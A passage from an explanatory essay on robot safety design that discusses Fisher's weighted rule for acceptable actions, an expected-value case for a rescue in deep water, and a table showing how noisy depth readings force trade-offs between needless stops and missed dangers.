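The weights κ (kappa) set how much each term counts. The second term includes material well-being, so it covers property. The agent's body has only modest value, but its mind has high value. An action is acceptable if it doesn't decrease the total. Fisher calls the terms costs, but the rule makes sense if they are benefits, since a rule against decreasing total costs would forbid improvements.

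The formula gives the robot a reason to enter deep water when someone is trapped there. Suppose the attempt has a 50% chance of preventing an injury weighted at 10,000, and a 30% chance of destroying a robot worth 500 whose mind is safely backed up. The expected gain is 5,000 and the expected loss is 150. An alarm based only on the risk to the motors would keep the robot out of the water.

Yet the rule doesn't require a rescue. Staying put is also acceptable, because it changes nothing and so doesn't decrease the total. Fisher chose this deliberately because he fears that machines with a duty to improve things would become suffocating helpers. The robot may therefore watch someone drown. A designer could add a duty to rescue when a person is in great danger and the robot would lose little by helping, but the robot would then need an alarm that detects danger to people at least as well as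 danger to itself.

### What tuning can't remove

The robot has to detect danger with imperfect sensors, however well its designers choose what to protect. Suppose shallow pools are 10 cm deep and deep ones are 40 cm. The error in a single camera reading follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 cm. In a year the robot meets 1,000 shallow pools and 10 deep ones. The loss from stopping needlessly is 6, the difference between a safe crossing and the detour, and the loss from driving into deep water is 504.

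| Robot stops if the estimated depth exceeds | Needless stops | Deep pools entered | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm, one reading | 500 | 0.2 | 3,115 |
| 25 cm, one reading | 159 | 1.6 | 1,752 |
| 40 cm, one reading | 23 | 5 | 2,657 |
| 25 cm, average of four readings | 23 | 0.2 | 251 |

With one reading, any change of threshold that prevents some misses adds false alarms, and vice versa. The middle of the three thresholds gives the smallest loss, but the robot still misjudges about one pool in six.

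Taking four readings halves the typical error and improves both numbers, provided the errors are independent. They may not be, because glare that makes the pool look shallow in one image may do so in all four. Also, if each reading takes half a second, the robot may be in the water before it finishes. It can slow down near every pool, but that makes all its deliveries later.

When a robot is too cautious, its owner may overcorrect. The owner hears about needless stops every week, and so is under constant pressure to raise the threshold. Raising it from 25 cm to 40 cm would cut needless stops from about 13 a month to two, which would probably please the owner. The robot would then enter five deep pools a year, but about two months in three would pass without one.
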